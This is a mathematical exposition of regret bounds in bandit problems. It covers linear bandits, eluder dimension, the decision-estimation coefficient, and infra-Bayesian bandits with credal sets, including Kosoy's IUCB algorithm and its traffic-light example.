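By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality again, the sum of the w_t is at most √T times the square root of the sum of their squares. With probability at least 1 − δ,

regret ≤ 2√β · √(2dT ln(1 + T/d)).

Since √β is of order √(d ln T), the regret is of order d√T ln T, or Õ(d√T), where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. The bound does not depend on the number of arms.

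With d = 10, δ = 0.01 and a million rounds, the regret bound is about 369,000, or 0.37 per round. With a million unrelated arms, the UCB bound takes 10 billion rounds to fall to a similar average, 0.38. That is 10,000 times as many rounds, which matches the rates. Up to constants and logarithms, reaching an average regret of ε takes K/ε² rounds with unrelated arms and d²/ε² with linear ones, and here K is 1,000,000 and d² is 100.

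### Why the regret is not lower

Dani and colleagues also proved a lower bound of order d√T. To see why, suppose a design consists of d yes/no choices, and each right choice adds Δ to the expected rating while each wrong one subtracts Δ. Learning which option is right for one choice takes about 1/Δ² rounds, even for a learner that already knows all the others. If Δ is 1/√T, the learner gets a constant share of the choices wrong throughout, so its regret is of order dΔT = d√T. The expected ratings stay between −1 and 1 as long as T is at least d².

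Regret also depends on the shape of the set of arms. If the only arms are the d coordinate directions, each arm has its own parameter, and the problem is an ordinary bandit with d unrelated arms. Its regret is of order √(dT), which is lower than d√T by a factor of √d. For any set of K arms, other algorithms achieve order √(dT), up to powers of ln(KT). The yes/no choices give 2^d designs, so ln K is proportional to d and this bound is no improvement.

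In the adversarial version of the problem, a learner with full information sees the whole reward vector after each round, while a learner with bandit feedback sees only its own reward. Earlier researchers conjectured that bandit feedback multiplies the regret by at most √d. Shamir (2015), in *On the Complexity of Bandit Linear Optimization*, disproved this by showing that the factor can be as large as d. Small changes to standard sets of arms are enough to produce a factor of d, although they make no difference to a learner with full information.

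The remaining gap between the upper and lower bounds is logarithmic, and for some sets of arms it has closed. In 2025, *Linear Bandits on Ellipsoids* gave the first algorithm whose regret on ellipsoidal sets of arms matches a lower bound up to a universal constant, and the algorithm is not optimistic.

The rate also improves if there is a gap g between the best arm and the next-best extreme point of the set of arms. Kosoy quotes a bound of order d²(ln T)³/g from Dani and colleagues. The gap is positive for a set with corners, such as a cube, whenever θ is not zero, but a set with a smooth boundary has no gap because some of its arms are always almost as good as the best.

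### One parameter and no way to learn

A small number of parameters does not guarantee low regret. Suppose the arms are the numbers between 0 and 1, and arm θ gives a reward of 1 while every other arm gives 0. This class has one real parameter. If θ is drawn uniformly at random, a learner that tries T arms has probability zero of finding it, because each try rules out only one number. The learner's regret is therefore T, for every T.

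*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) gives a finite example with A arms, in which the best arm has reward 1 and the others have reward ½. The logarithm of the number of hypotheses is only ln A, but any learner's regret over T rounds is of order A or T, whichever is smaller. With a million arms, ln A is 13.8, and a learner has only a 0.1% chance of finding the best arm within 1,000 rounds.

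In online classification, the class of rules that each flag a single point was among the easiest, with a Littlestone dimension of 1. The adversary has to present the flagged point to cause a mistake, which reveals it to the learner, whereas in the bandit problem the learner has to search for it.

The covering argument required hypotheses to change smoothly with their parameters, and the example with a single rewarding arm violates this. But making the rewards smooth does not help much. Suppose the reward falls in a straight line from 1 at θ to 0 at a distance of 0.0000005. About ten million hypotheses, a number whose natural logarithm is about 16, are enough to approximate every reward function to within 0.1. The learner may still have to try about a million arms, because any one of a million non-overlapping intervals could contain all the reward.

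According to Foster and Rakhlin, generalising across decisions is in some sense harder than generalising across contexts. If the provider had only K designs but knew something about each user before choosing, it could achieve regret of order √(KT ln|F|), where F is the class of hypotheses about how ratings depend on the user and the design. A class of a million hypotheses would then add a factor of only √13.8. When there are many designs, the bound needs a second quantity to describe how much can be learned about one design from the rating of another.

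### The eluder dimension

Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy introduced such a quantity, the eluder dimension. It is the length of the longest sequence of arms in which every new arm can still surprise a learner who knows the earlier ones well. Let f* be the true reward function and ε a positive number. For each arm π_t in the sequence, the class must contain a function f with

|f(π_t) − f*(π_t)| > ε and Σ (f(π_i) − f*(π_i))² ≤ ε²,

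where the sum runs over the earlier arms. So f is almost indistinguishable from the truth on the earlier arms, but clearly wrong on the new one. The eluder dimension at scale ε is the greatest such length for any f* in the class and any scale of at least ε.

If only one of A arms gives a reward, the sequence can contain every arm except that one. For each arm j in the sequence, the hypothesis that j gives the reward agrees with the truth on all the earlier arms and differs at j. The eluder dimension is therefore A − 1, and it is infinite if θ can be any real number.

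For linear classes it is of order d ln(1/ε), which we can prove by reusing the determinant. Let u be the difference between two parameter vectors, so u is at most 2 long, and let V be (ε²/4)·I plus the sum of xxᵀ over the earlier arms. Then uᵀVu is at most 2ε². A new arm x with |x·u| > ε must have xᵀV⁻¹x > ½, so adding it multiplies the determinant by more than 1.5. After k arms, the growth in the determinant is at most (1 + 4k/(dε²))^d, which gives

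k ln 1.5 ≤ d ln(1 + 4k/(dε²)).

For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, k can be at most 224. Doubling d doubles the limit.

This gives a regret bound when the learner uses a general version of the optimistic algorithm. The algorithm keeps all functions in F whose squared error on past rewards is within β² = 8 ln(|F|/δ) of the smallest, and plays the arm with the highest reward under any of them. The regret in a round is at most the width of the set of kept functions at the chosen arm.

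Suppose the width exceeds α in some round. Then some remaining function is wrong by more than α on the chosen arm, while its total squared error on the earlier arms is at most a constant times β². Any group of earlier arms that would have determined the new arm's reward to within α uses up at least α² of that total, so there can be only about β²/α² separate groups of this kind. If wide rounds were much more frequent than β²/α² times the eluder dimension, some arm would have more groups than this. So wide rounds are rare, and adding up the widths at all scales gives regret of order

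√(E · T · ln(|F|/δ)),

where E is the eluder dimension at scale 1/√T. For a linear class, E is about d ln T. If we replace the infinite class by a fine list, the logarithm of its length is also of order d ln T, and we recover Õ(d√T).

The result extends to generalised linear models, in which a fixed function σ transforms the inner product. If the slope of σ lies between μ and L, the eluder dimension grows by a factor of at most about (L/μ)². For the logistic function with scores between −1 and 1, the slope lies between 0.197 and 0.25, so this factor is about 1.6.

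If the slope can be zero, the eluder dimension can be very large. Foster and Rakhlin cite a lower bound of order e^d for a single ReLU unit, whether its output is treated as a reward or a loss. When the output is a reward, the problem can be this hard. In d dimensions, we can choose exponentially many arms and give each its own weight vector under which only that arm has a positive score. The ReLU turns all other scores into zero, which recreates the problem where only one arm has a positive reward. When the output is a loss, the problem is easier, because every round with a nonzero loss gives the learner a noisy linear measurement of the weights. Foster and Rakhlin note that another algorithm can do better in this case than the eluder dimension suggests.

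### When optimism fails

Foster and Rakhlin use an example called the "cheating code" to show that optimism itself can be the problem. There are A ordinary arms with rewards between 0 and 1, and log₂A extra arms whose expected rewards encode the number of the best ordinary arm in binary. The i-th extra arm has an expected reward of −1 if the i-th digit is 1, and 0 otherwise.

With about a million ordinary arms, there are 20 extra ones. A learner can try each extra arm a few times, read off the number of the best arm and play it from then on. Its regret is of order log₂A · ln(log₂A/δ), which does not grow with T. The optimistic algorithm ignores the extra arms because their reward is at most 0 under every hypothesis. It therefore has to search the ordinary arms one by one, and its regret is of order √(AT).

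### The decision-estimation coefficient

A better measure should reflect the best possible trade between reward and information. Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced one in 2021, the decision-estimation coefficient. For a class F, an estimate f̂ of the reward function and a number γ > 0, it is

dec_γ(F, f̂) = min_p max_f E[f(π_f) − f(π) − γ(f(π) − f̂(π))²].

Here p is a probability distribution over arms, f is any function in F, π_f is its best arm, and the expectation is over an arm π drawn from p. The learner picks p, and then an opponent picks the worst f. The value is the expected regret of the random arm minus γ times the expected squared difference between f and the estimate f̂ at that arm. If the value is small, any hypothesis that would cause large regret also predicts rewards noticeably different from f̂, so the learner would soon notice if that hypothesis were true. The largest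 value over all estimates f̂, written dec_γ(F), depends only on the class and γ.

The matching algorithm, Estimation-to-Decisions, computes an estimate in each round and draws an arm from the p that attains the minimum. By definition, the expected regret in the round is at most dec_γ(F) plus γ times the expected squared error of the estimate. Summing over T rounds gives

regret ≤ dec_γ(F) · T + γ · (total squared estimation error).

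For a finite class, a standard method keeps the total estimation error to order ln(|F|/δ), and the learner can choose γ to balance the two terms.

For K unrelated arms, the minimum is exactly (K − 1)/(4γ). The best p gives each arm the probability 1/(λ + 4γ·gap), where the gap is how far its estimated reward falls below the highest estimate, and λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If γ = 100 and nine of ten arms are estimated to be 0.1 worse than the best, the learner plays the arm with the highest estimate 78% of the time and each of the others 2.4%.

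For linear classes, the coefficient is of order d/γ. Let Σ be the average of xxᵀ when the learner draws arms from some distribution. The average of xᵀΣ⁻¹x is the trace of Σ⁻¹Σ, which is d, as in linear regression. Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that some distribution makes xᵀΣ⁻¹x at most d for every arm. If z² is the estimate's average squared error under this distribution, the estimate's error on any arm is at most z√d. Subtracting γz² leaves at most d/(4γ), whatever z is. The algorithm combines this distribution with a preference for arms that look good, which limits the regret from exploring.

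The table compares the two measures. Its last row assumes payoffs of 0 and 1.

| Class | Eluder dimension at a small scale ε | Decision-estimation coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| K unrelated arms | K | (K − 1)/(4γ) |
| Linear, d parameters | order d ln(1/ε) | order d/γ |
| Cheating code, A ordinary arms | at least A | order log₂A/γ |
| One paying arm among A | A − 1 | at least 1 − (1 + γ)/A |

The last entry comes from an estimate of zero for every arm. Whatever p the learner chooses, some arm has probability at most 1/A, and the opponent puts the reward on that arm. With a million arms and γ = 1,000, the coefficient is at least 0.998, so the bound is almost as large as T. If θ can be any real number, the coefficient is 1 for every γ.

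For linear classes, balancing the two terms gives regret of order √(dT ln|F|). If the list F is fine enough for T rounds, ln|F| is of order d ln T, so the regret is again Õ(d√T). The rate contains d rather than √d because the dimension appears twice under the root, once from exploring the arms and once from estimating the reward function.

### How tight the coefficient is

The eluder dimension gives only an upper bound, and the cheating code shows that it can be exponentially too large. The decision-estimation coefficient also gives a lower bound on the regret of any learner. The lower bound uses a constrained version, in which the opponent may pick only functions whose average squared difference from f̂ under p is at most 1/T. *Tight Bounds for γ-Regret via the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (Glasgow and Rakhlin, 2023) summarises an earlier result of Foster and colleagues that, under mild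 conditions, the best achievable regret lies between T times this coefficient divided by a factor of order ln T and T times this coefficient multiplied by a factor of order ln|F|.

Glasgow and Rakhlin removed the ln T from the lower bound. If all hypotheses have the same best reward, their lower bound is T times the coefficient, with a leading constant of 1, apart from small additive terms. They needed this precision to study learners that aim for only a fixed fraction of the best reward, because losing a constant factor would make the result meaningless in that setting.

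The factor ln|F| in the upper bound is harder to remove, because in some problems it reflects a real difficulty. The coordinate directions and the yes/no designs both have a coefficient of order d/γ, but the best regret is of order √(dT) for the coordinate directions and d√T for the yes/no designs. So no bound that depends only on T and this coefficient can be tight for both.

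## What is an infra-Bayesian bandit?

The regret bound for linear bandits assumes that the expected reward of every arm x is exactly x·θ for some vector θ. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, consider such assumptions unrealistic for a learner that acts in the physical world. Describing the world exactly would take an astronomically large number of states, and the world's computational complexity is far beyond the learner's. The learner may also be part of the world it is trying to model. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* points out that no learner can specify a hypothesis more computationally complex than itself, so it can't perfectly model an environment that contains it.

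A class without a correct hypothesis sometimes gives good predictions. Laplace's rule assumes independent tosses of a coin with a fixed bias. If the tosses strictly alternate between heads and tails, its prediction approaches ½, which is the best that any fixed bias can do. But suppose the tosses are one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. After the run of 16 heads, there have been 21 heads in 31 tosses, and the rule gives heads a probability of 2/3. The next 32 tosses are all tails, but the predicted probability of heads stays above ½ for the first 11 of them. The same happens on a larger scale in every later run, so the predictions never become reliable.

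In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Appel (writing as Diffractor) and Vanessa Kosoy note that VC theory extends naturally to the agnostic case, but that few comparable results exist for problems in which the learner's actions affect what it observes. They propose hypotheses that describe only part of the environment. For example, a learner that can't predict a sequence of bits may still discover that every other bit is a 0.

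Kosoy and Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical framework based on this idea, in 2020. It came out of Kosoy's AI alignment research agenda, which aims to prove statements about how an AI will behave in an unknown environment.

### Credal sets and the worst case

A single probability distribution can't represent a hypothesis that leaves something unspecified, so infra-Bayesianism uses a credal set, which is a closed convex set of probability distributions. For example, the credal set for "every other bit is a 0" contains every distribution over bit sequences in which those bits are 0 with probability 1, however the remaining bits behave.

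Kosoy illustrates the idea with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second holds 100 balls in unknown proportions. People can bet on the colour of a ball drawn from either urn and win $100 if they are right. They usually value red and black equally, but they value both bets on the second urn less than those on the first. No single probability explains this, because if red has probability p, the two bets on an urn are worth 100p and 100(1 − p) dollars, which add up to $100 for either urn. If p can instead be anything from 0.4 to 0.6 for the second urn, each bet on that urn is worth only $40 in the worst case.

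The worst-case expected reward of a decision is the smallest expected reward that any distribution in the credal set gives it. Adding mixtures and limits of the set's own distributions doesn't change this minimum, so we can require credal sets to be closed and convex without loss of generality.

Randomising can improve the worst case. Someone who tosses a fair coin to choose between red and black has an expected win of $50, whatever the second urn contains. But with a single distribution, some fixed decision is always at least as good as any random one. To allow for randomising in a bandit, we can treat each way of mixing arms as a separate arm.

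*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* also applies credal sets to an opponent, Omega, who can predict the learner. Omega asks one of two yes/no questions, whose answers are independent and equally likely to be yes or no. The learner can decline to answer. A right answer wins $1.10 and a wrong one costs $1. Omega knows what the learner would answer to each question and asks one that the learner will get wrong, if there is one. The learner therefore wins only if both answers would have been right, which has probability ¼, and loses 47.5 cents per bet on average. A learner who ignored Omega's predictions would expect to gain 5 cents per bet and would answer. A learner whose credal set covers every way Omega might choose the question will decline.

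### One round of play

In a robust bandit, a hypothesis H assigns a credal set H(x) to each arm x. The learner knows the class of hypotheses and the reward function r, but not which hypothesis is true. Each round has three steps.

1. The learner chooses an arm x, using the arms and outcomes of earlier rounds.
2. Nature chooses a distribution from H(x). Its choice can depend on everything that has happened so far, including the arm just chosen.
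3. The learner observes an outcome y drawn from this distribution and receives the reward r(x, y).

"Nature" stands for whatever determines the distribution. Kosoy describes the adversary as mainly a metaphor for features of the world that are hard or impossible to model explicitly.

If H is true, the worst-case expected reward of arm x is

m_H(x) = min E[r(x, y)], over all distributions in H(x).

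The maximin value V(H) is the largest m_H(x) of any arm. Regret over T rounds compares the learner with an arm that attains this value:

regret = T · V(H) − min E[r(x_1, y_1) + … + r(x_T, y_T)],

where the minimum is over everything that nature can do without leaving the credal sets. A regret bound for the class has to hold for every H in it.

If every credal set contains only one distribution, the problem is a stochastic bandit. V(H) is then the expected reward of the best arm, and regret has its usual definition. In general, we can view the problem as a repeated zero-sum game between the learner and nature. V(H) is the value of the game, but the learner doesn't know at the start which game it is playing.

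Kosoy calls these problems imprecise bandits, after imprecise probability theory, the field that studies credal sets. Appel and Kosoy call their models robust, a term already used for decision problems in which nature can choose from a set of distributions at every step. The name "infra-Bayesian" comes from the wider framework, where the prefix "infra" marks the counterpart of a concept from probability theory. For instance, an infradistribution is the counterpart of a distribution, and a credal set is a special case of an infradistribution.

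Kosoy left "infra-Bayesian" out of her title because her algorithm isn't Bayesian in any non-trivial sense. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior over the hypotheses, and we would judge it by its average regret under that prior. Kosoy's algorithm uses no prior, and its regret bound holds for the worst hypothesis in the class.

### Traffic lights and an unpredictable split

Kosoy's main example is a simplified traffic problem. Two roads leave a residential neighbourhood, one to the beach and one to the cinema. A through road crosses both, with traffic lights at each crossing. Each day the learner sets how long the lights at each crossing stay green and how long they stay red for the residents. An arm therefore consists of four durations, and there are infinitely many arms. The outcome is the number of trips that day to the beach (b), to the cinema (c) and on the through road (t), each scaled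 to lie between 0 and 1.

The reward is minus the total time drivers spend waiting at red lights. Suppose residents at one crossing have a green light for g seconds and then a red light for s seconds. A resident meets a red light with probability s/(g + s) and then waits s/2 seconds on average, which gives an average wait of s²/(2(g + s)). Drivers on the through road have a red light while the residents have a green one, so their average wait is g²/(2(g + s)).

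Two unknown constants describe the traffic. The expected number of trips on the through road is θ_t. The residents want a fixed amount of leisure, so the expected number of trips to the beach and the cinema together is θ_r. How these trips divide between the two can depend on the weather, the films showing or the traffic lights themselves. The hypothesis leaves this open, so its credal set contains every distribution with

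E[t] = θ_t and E[b + c] = θ_r.

We can work out the maximin value for particular numbers. Let θ_r be 0.8 and θ_t be 0.05, and let every duration lie between 20 and 60 seconds. In the worst case, all the residents take the road with the longer wait, so the best guarantee comes from setting both crossings alike. Minimising the total then gives the residents 40 seconds of green and 20 of red. A resident waits 3.33 seconds on average, and a driver on the through road waits 13.33 seconds at each crossing. In these units, the expected total is

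0.8 × 3.33 + 0.05 × 2 × 13.33 = 4.

The maximin value is therefore −4, and these settings give the same total however the residents divide their trips. A learner that doesn't know θ_r and θ_t has to estimate them from the daily counts before it can find the right durations.

Neither of the classical settings fits this problem. It isn't a stochastic bandit, because the split can change from day to day and depend on earlier settings of the lights. Bounds for adversarial bandits need either a limited number of arms or a reward that depends on the arm in some regular way. Here there are infinitely many arms, and drivers might abruptly switch from the beach to the cinema when some duration passes a threshold.

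### What the benchmark gives up

The benchmark for adversarial bandits is the best arm in hindsight, which depends on what every arm would have earned in every round. Kosoy notes that this benchmark isn't defined for a robust bandit, because nature chooses a distribution only for the arm the learner has picked.

In some related problems, regret against the best action in hindsight is defined but too demanding. Appel and Kosoy cite a family of robust decision problems with several steps per round, in which this regret can be exponential in the number of steps. This result does not apply to regret against the maximin value.

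The drawback is that a learner can have no regret and still miss an opportunity. Suppose every resident goes to the beach every day, however the lights are set. With the maximin settings, the expected waiting time is 4 a day and the regret is zero. But the best settings for this behaviour give the residents 60 seconds of green and 20 of red at the beach crossing, and the reverse at the cinema crossing. The waiting time is then 3.25. The maximin benchmark doesn't reflect this improvement because the same settings would lead to a waiting time of 19.25 if everyone went to the cinema.

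How much the learner gives up depends on the hypothesis class. Several hypotheses can be true of the same environment, since one may be more specific than another. Appel and Kosoy note that if a learner has low regret for every hypothesis in the class, its average reward will be close to or above the highest maximin value among the true hypotheses. Suppose we add to the traffic class the hypothesis that all residents always go to the beach, with the same two constants. If this hypothesis is true, a learner with low regret must bring the waiting time down to about 3.25. Adding specific hypotheses makes the guarantee stronger when they are true, but it also gives the learner a larger class to learn.

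### The linear class

With infinitely many arms, a useful regret bound needs some connection between the hypotheses. Kosoy assumes a linear one, which generalises the linear bandit. We write an outcome as a vector y whose first coordinate, y_0, is always 1, so that a condition with a constant term is still linear in y. A hypothesis is a vector z in a space of dimension D_Z. At arm x, it allows every distribution whose expected outcome y satisfies

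F(x, z, y) = 0.

For each fixed arm x, the function F is bilinear in y and z, meaning that it is linear in each when the other is fixed. Its values are vectors with D_W coordinates, so each hypothesis puts D_W linear conditions on the expected outcome. F may depend on x in any continuous way.

In the traffic example, the outcome is y = (1, b, c, t) and the hypothesis is z = (1, θ_r, θ_t). With z_0, z_1 and z_2 for the coordinates of z, the two coordinates of F are

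z_0(b + c) − z_1y_0 and z_0t − z_2y_0.

Setting both to zero gives b + c = θ_r and t = θ_t for the expected numbers of trips. D_W is 2. D_Z is 3, one more than the number of unknown constants, but the extra coordinate z_0 adds no degree of freedom, because multiplying z by any nonzero number gives the same conditions.

The definition also includes several technical assumptions. The vectors z that represent hypotheses must form a closed and bounded set. Every hypothesis must allow at least one expected outcome at each arm, and its D_W conditions must be independent of each other. The reward must be a convex function of the outcome and must not change by more than the outcome does, as measured in a suitable norm. Because the reward is convex, the worst-case expected reward is the smallest r(x, y) among the allowed expected outcomes y. If the reward isn't convex, we can replace it with a convex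 function that has the same worst-case values, although this function may be steeper.

The restriction to expected outcomes still allows some conditions on other statistics. For example, we can put a condition on the variance of a quantity by including its square in the outcome as well.

To recover the ordinary linear bandit with d parameters, we let the outcome contain only the reward, so y = (1, r), and use the single condition

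(x·θ)y_0 − z_0r = 0, with z = (1, θ).

This fixes the expected reward of arm x at x·θ. Nature can still change the shape of the reward distribution from round to round, but not its mean, so the worst-case expected reward is also x·θ. The maximin value is therefore the expected reward of the best arm, and the regret is the same as before. D_W is 1 and D_Z is d + 1. Kosoy leaves out z_0 and gives D_Z as d, but the condition is then not strictly linear in z.

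In another of Kosoy's examples, unlike the traffic example, the credal set depends on the arm. Each round has one of three outcomes, and the reward is 1 for the third and 0 for the others. The arms and the hypotheses are angles. Under hypothesis θ, the credal set at arm x is a line segment through the uniform distribution, and its direction depends on x + θ. In the best direction, the third outcome has a probability of exactly 1/3, while the other two can share the rest in any proportion, so the maximin value is 1/3. Turning the segment by 15 degrees lowers the worst-case expected reward to 0.21, and turning it by 30 degrees lowers it to zero, so the learner has to find the right angle fairly precisely. Although the hypothesis has only one parameter, D_Z is 2, because the condition on the distribution is linear in cos θ and sin θ rather than in θ.

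### Mistakes without noise

Kosoy has also described a simplified model without random noise, in which the dimension directly limits the number of mistakes. The hypotheses are vectors in a space of dimension D. Outcome o of arm a is possible under hypothesis h exactly when F(a, o, h) = 0, and this equation is linear in h for any fixed a and o. Nature may pick any outcome possible under the true hypothesis, h*. The maximin value V(h) is now the highest reward that any arm can guarantee if h is true. The learner makes a mistake whenever it earns less than V(h*).

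The learner keeps all the hypotheses that fit every outcome so far. In each round, it picks the hypothesis h with the highest maximin value V(h) from those it has kept, and plays the arm that guarantees V(h) if h is true. The true hypothesis h* is always among those it keeps, so V(h) is at least V(h*).

If the reward is at least V(h), it is also at least V(h*), and the learner has made no mistake. If the reward is lower than V(h), the outcome is impossible under h, because every outcome that h allows at this arm has a reward of at least V(h). The learner can therefore discard h.

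The learner also discards every other hypothesis that violates the equation F(a, o, h) = 0. The remaining hypotheses all lie in the linear subspace that this equation defines, but h does not. Since h had survived until this round, the span of the surviving hypotheses loses at least one dimension. This can happen at most D times, so the learner makes at most D mistakes, however many arms, hypotheses and rounds there are.

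With D = 10, for example, the learner makes at most ten mistakes. It may make fewer, because one outcome can remove several dimensions at once. If the traffic example had no random variation, the counts from the first day would determine both θ_r and θ_t. The space spanned by the remaining hypotheses would shrink from three dimensions to one, and the learner would make no mistakes after that day.

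The proof resembles Littlestone's, in which each mistake also lowers a dimension, but it requires every outcome to give the learner an equation. The labels in the threshold example gave only inequalities, and the adversary could force mistakes indefinitely.

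## How does regret in infra-Bayesian bandits grow with the dimension?

Kosoy assumes that the hypotheses lie in a low-dimensional linear space, which she describes as a common kind of assumption in learning theory. She regards the resulting regret bound as an instance of a general theme, that generalisation bounds scale with the dimension of the hypothesis class. The noiseless model fits this theme because a learner with D-dimensional hypotheses makes at most D mistakes. With noise, a single outcome no longer gives an exact equation for the true hypothesis, so the learner has to average many outcomes before it can discard any hypotheses. Three theorems bound the regret in this case. None of the bounds grows with the number of hypotheses or arms, but they grow at different rates with the dimension, and one of them uses the dimensions of the arms and outcomes instead of the dimension of the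 hypothesis class.

### The IUCB algorithm

Kosoy's algorithm, imprecise UCB (IUCB), applies the optimism of UCB to credal sets. It keeps a confidence set of hypotheses that fit the outcomes so far, starting with the whole class. It then repeats four steps.

1. It picks the optimistic hypothesis, which is the one with the highest maximin value in the confidence set.
2. It plays the best arm x for that hypothesis again and again, and updates the average outcome ȳ after each round.
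3. It stops when the average is precise enough to rule out a large part of the confidence set.
4. It discards the hypotheses that fit the average badly.

A vector z fits the average exactly if F(x, z, ȳ) = 0. For a fixed arm and average, this equation is linear in z, so its solutions form a subspace U. In the traffic example, suppose the daily averages are 0.79 for trips to the beach and cinema together and 0.06 for trips on the through road. Then U consists of the multiples of (1, 0.79, 0.06), and the hypothesis with θ_r = 0.79 and θ_t = 0.06 fits exactly. In an ordinary linear bandit, an arm's average reward gives only one equation, x·θ = r̄, so many vectors θ fit it.

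The distance between a hypothesis and U measures how badly the hypothesis fits. After τ rounds with the same arm, the random error in the average is of order 1/√τ. IUCB therefore keeps the hypotheses within η/√τ of U, where η is a tolerance chosen in advance. It ends the cycle as soon as some hypothesis in the confidence set is at least 2(D_Z + 1)η/√τ from U.

The cut thus reduces the largest distance from U by a factor of at least 2(D_Z + 1), which is 22 for D_Z = 10. The cycle ends after a few rounds if some hypotheses fit the outcomes very badly, but if they all fit well, the learner may play the same arm until the last round.

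### Why optimism limits the regret

If the true hypothesis stays in the confidence set, then, as in the noiseless model, the learner has no regret in a cycle when the optimistic hypothesis allows what the learner observes, which is now the average outcome ȳ. This step uses the assumption that the reward is a convex function of the outcome.

If the optimistic hypothesis doesn't allow ȳ, the regret per round is at most the distance from ȳ to the nearest expected outcome it allows. Kosoy proves that this distance is at most 4(1/S + 1) times the distance from the hypothesis to U. S is between 0 and 1, and is small if the conditions of some hypothesis are nearly tangent to the set of outcomes.

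Until the last round of a cycle, every hypothesis in the confidence set is less than 2(D_Z + 1)η/√τ away from U. Multiplying by τ rounds, and allowing for one final round that costs at most the range C of the reward, we get

regret in a cycle ≤ 8(1/S + 1)(D_Z + 1)η√τ + C.

The cycle lengths τ add up to at most T, so if there are k cycles, the sum of √τ over them is at most √(kT). The total regret is therefore of order (1/S)·D_Z·η·√(kT) + kC. To finish the proof, we need an upper bound on k.

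### Counting the cycles

Each deep cut removes at least a fixed share of the confidence set's volume. Kosoy's lemma covers cuts that keep only the points of a D-dimensional convex set whose distance from some plane is at most 1/(D + 1) of the largest such distance in the set. Such a cut removes at least 1/e² of the volume, or about 13.5%.

To prove it, let v be a point at the largest distance, and let the slice be where the set meets the edge of the kept region on v's side. The cone from v to this slice lies in the set, and the cut removes it. Every line from v to a kept point passes through the slice, so extending the cone to the other edge of the kept region covers everything we keep. The extended cone is longer by a factor of 1 + 2/D, so its volume is larger by a factor of (1 + 2/D)^D, which is less than e². The removed cone therefore has at least 1/e² of the extended cone's volume, and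 the cut removes at least that share of the whole set.

Shallower cuts would remove too little of the volume. If the set is a ten-dimensional cone, cutting off the top half of its height removes only 2^(−10) of its volume, or 0.1%, while keeping only the lowest eleventh removes 39%. IUCB cuts twice as deep as the lemma requires, which leaves room for small errors in the next step.

A convex set with a width of at least w in every direction has at least (w/2D)^D times the volume of the unit ball. As cuts shrink the volume, the set must therefore eventually become narrower than 2/√T in some direction. Uncertainty of this size adds regret of order 1/√T per round, or √T in total, so the proof can drop that direction by projecting the set onto the remaining ones. It then restarts the count of cuts with one dimension fewer.

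The set can lose a dimension in this way at most D_Z times. Before each loss, there is room for at most about 6.9·D_Z·ln(D_Z·R·√T) cuts, where R is the largest norm of any hypothesis vector. The number of cycles that matter is therefore at most

k ≤ 6.9·D_Z²·ln(D_Z·R·√T).

The proof deals separately with the remaining cycles, in which every hypothesis already lies close to U. The regret from these cycles is of order D_Z²√T/S. A single mistake removed a dimension in the noiseless case, but with noise a dimension is removed gradually over many cycles.

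### Kosoy's bound

The tolerance η must be large enough for the true hypothesis to survive every cut with high probability. Kosoy chooses η of order R·D_W^(5/6), up to logarithmic factors. Substituting this and the limit on k gives an expected regret of

Õ(R S⁻¹ D_Z² D_W^(5/6) √T + D_Z² C).

The three quantities besides the dimensions are:

- R, the size of the largest hypothesis vector, which acts like a condition number;
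- S, a measure of how far the hypotheses' conditions stay from tangency to the outcome set;
- C, the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward.

Doubling D_Z quadruples the regret bound. One factor of D_Z comes from the depth of the cuts and the other from the square root of the number of cycles. Halving the average regret takes about four times as many rounds, so keeping it the same when D_Z doubles takes 16 times as many.

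The unusual exponent of D_W comes from how the proof handles noise. The average outcome has to satisfy D_W conditions approximately, and the proof controls each one separately before applying the union bound. To combine them, Kosoy uses a 1995 theorem that compares an arbitrary norm with the sum of absolute values, and this comparison can introduce a factor of order D_W^(5/6). For a finite number m of possible outcomes, her thesis replaces D_W^(5/6) with √(D_W ln(m/D_W)). She doesn't know whether a regret bound has to depend on D_W at all.

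The regret bound does not depend on the number of arms because IUCB only plays arms that are best for some hypothesis, and the benchmark is also such an arm. Removing all other arms would not change the algorithm or the regret. The relevant arms therefore have at most as many dimensions as the hypotheses, even if the full set of arms is much larger.

For an ordinary linear bandit with d parameters, Kosoy calculates that S is 1, R is at most 2, D_W is 1 and D_Z is d. The bound is then Õ(d²√T), a factor of d above the best possible rate of Õ(d√T). Since linear bandits are a special case of infra-Bayesian bandits, no bound for the whole framework can grow more slowly than D_Z√T. Kosoy left open how to close this gap in a natural way.

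### A decision-estimation coefficient for credal sets

Appel and Kosoy reduced D_Z² to D_Z with a different kind of algorithm. They extended Estimation-to-Decisions to credal sets, which required changing both the decision-estimation coefficient and the estimation method.

The estimate assigns a distribution P̂(x) over outcomes to each arm x. The learner now has to compare this single distribution with the credal set H(x) of a hypothesis. Appel and Kosoy use the squared Hellinger distance, which for two distributions P and Q is

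½ Σ (√P(y) − √Q(y))²,

and take its smallest value over all distributions in H(x). We can write the result as h²(P̂(x), H(x)). It is zero if P̂(x) belongs to the credal set. Suppose a hypothesis allows any probability of red between 0.4 and 0.6. An estimate of 0.5 then has distance zero, whereas an estimate of 0.8 has a squared distance of 0.024, measured from the nearest allowed value, 0.6.

The robust coefficient, which Appel and Kosoy call the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient, is

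dec_ε = min_p max_μ E[V(H) − r̂(x)], subject to E[h²(P̂(x), H(x))] ≤ ε².

The learner picks a distribution p over arms, then an opponent picks a distribution μ over hypotheses. V(H) is the maximin value, and r̂(x) is the expected reward of arm x according to the estimate. The coefficient for the whole class is the largest coefficient over all possible estimates.

As in the constrained version for ordinary bandits, the opponent may choose only hypotheses close to the estimate, but the limit is less strict here. The coefficient is called "fuzzy" because the probabilities in μ may add up to less than 1. If a hypothesis has an average squared distance of 2ε², for example, the opponent can choose it with probability ½ and choose nothing otherwise, so half of its regret counts. The coefficient therefore limits the regret even for hypotheses somewhat further from the estimate than ε. It equals the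 earlier version with a penalty γ if we add γε² to that version, replace negative values with zero, and choose the γ that gives the smallest result.

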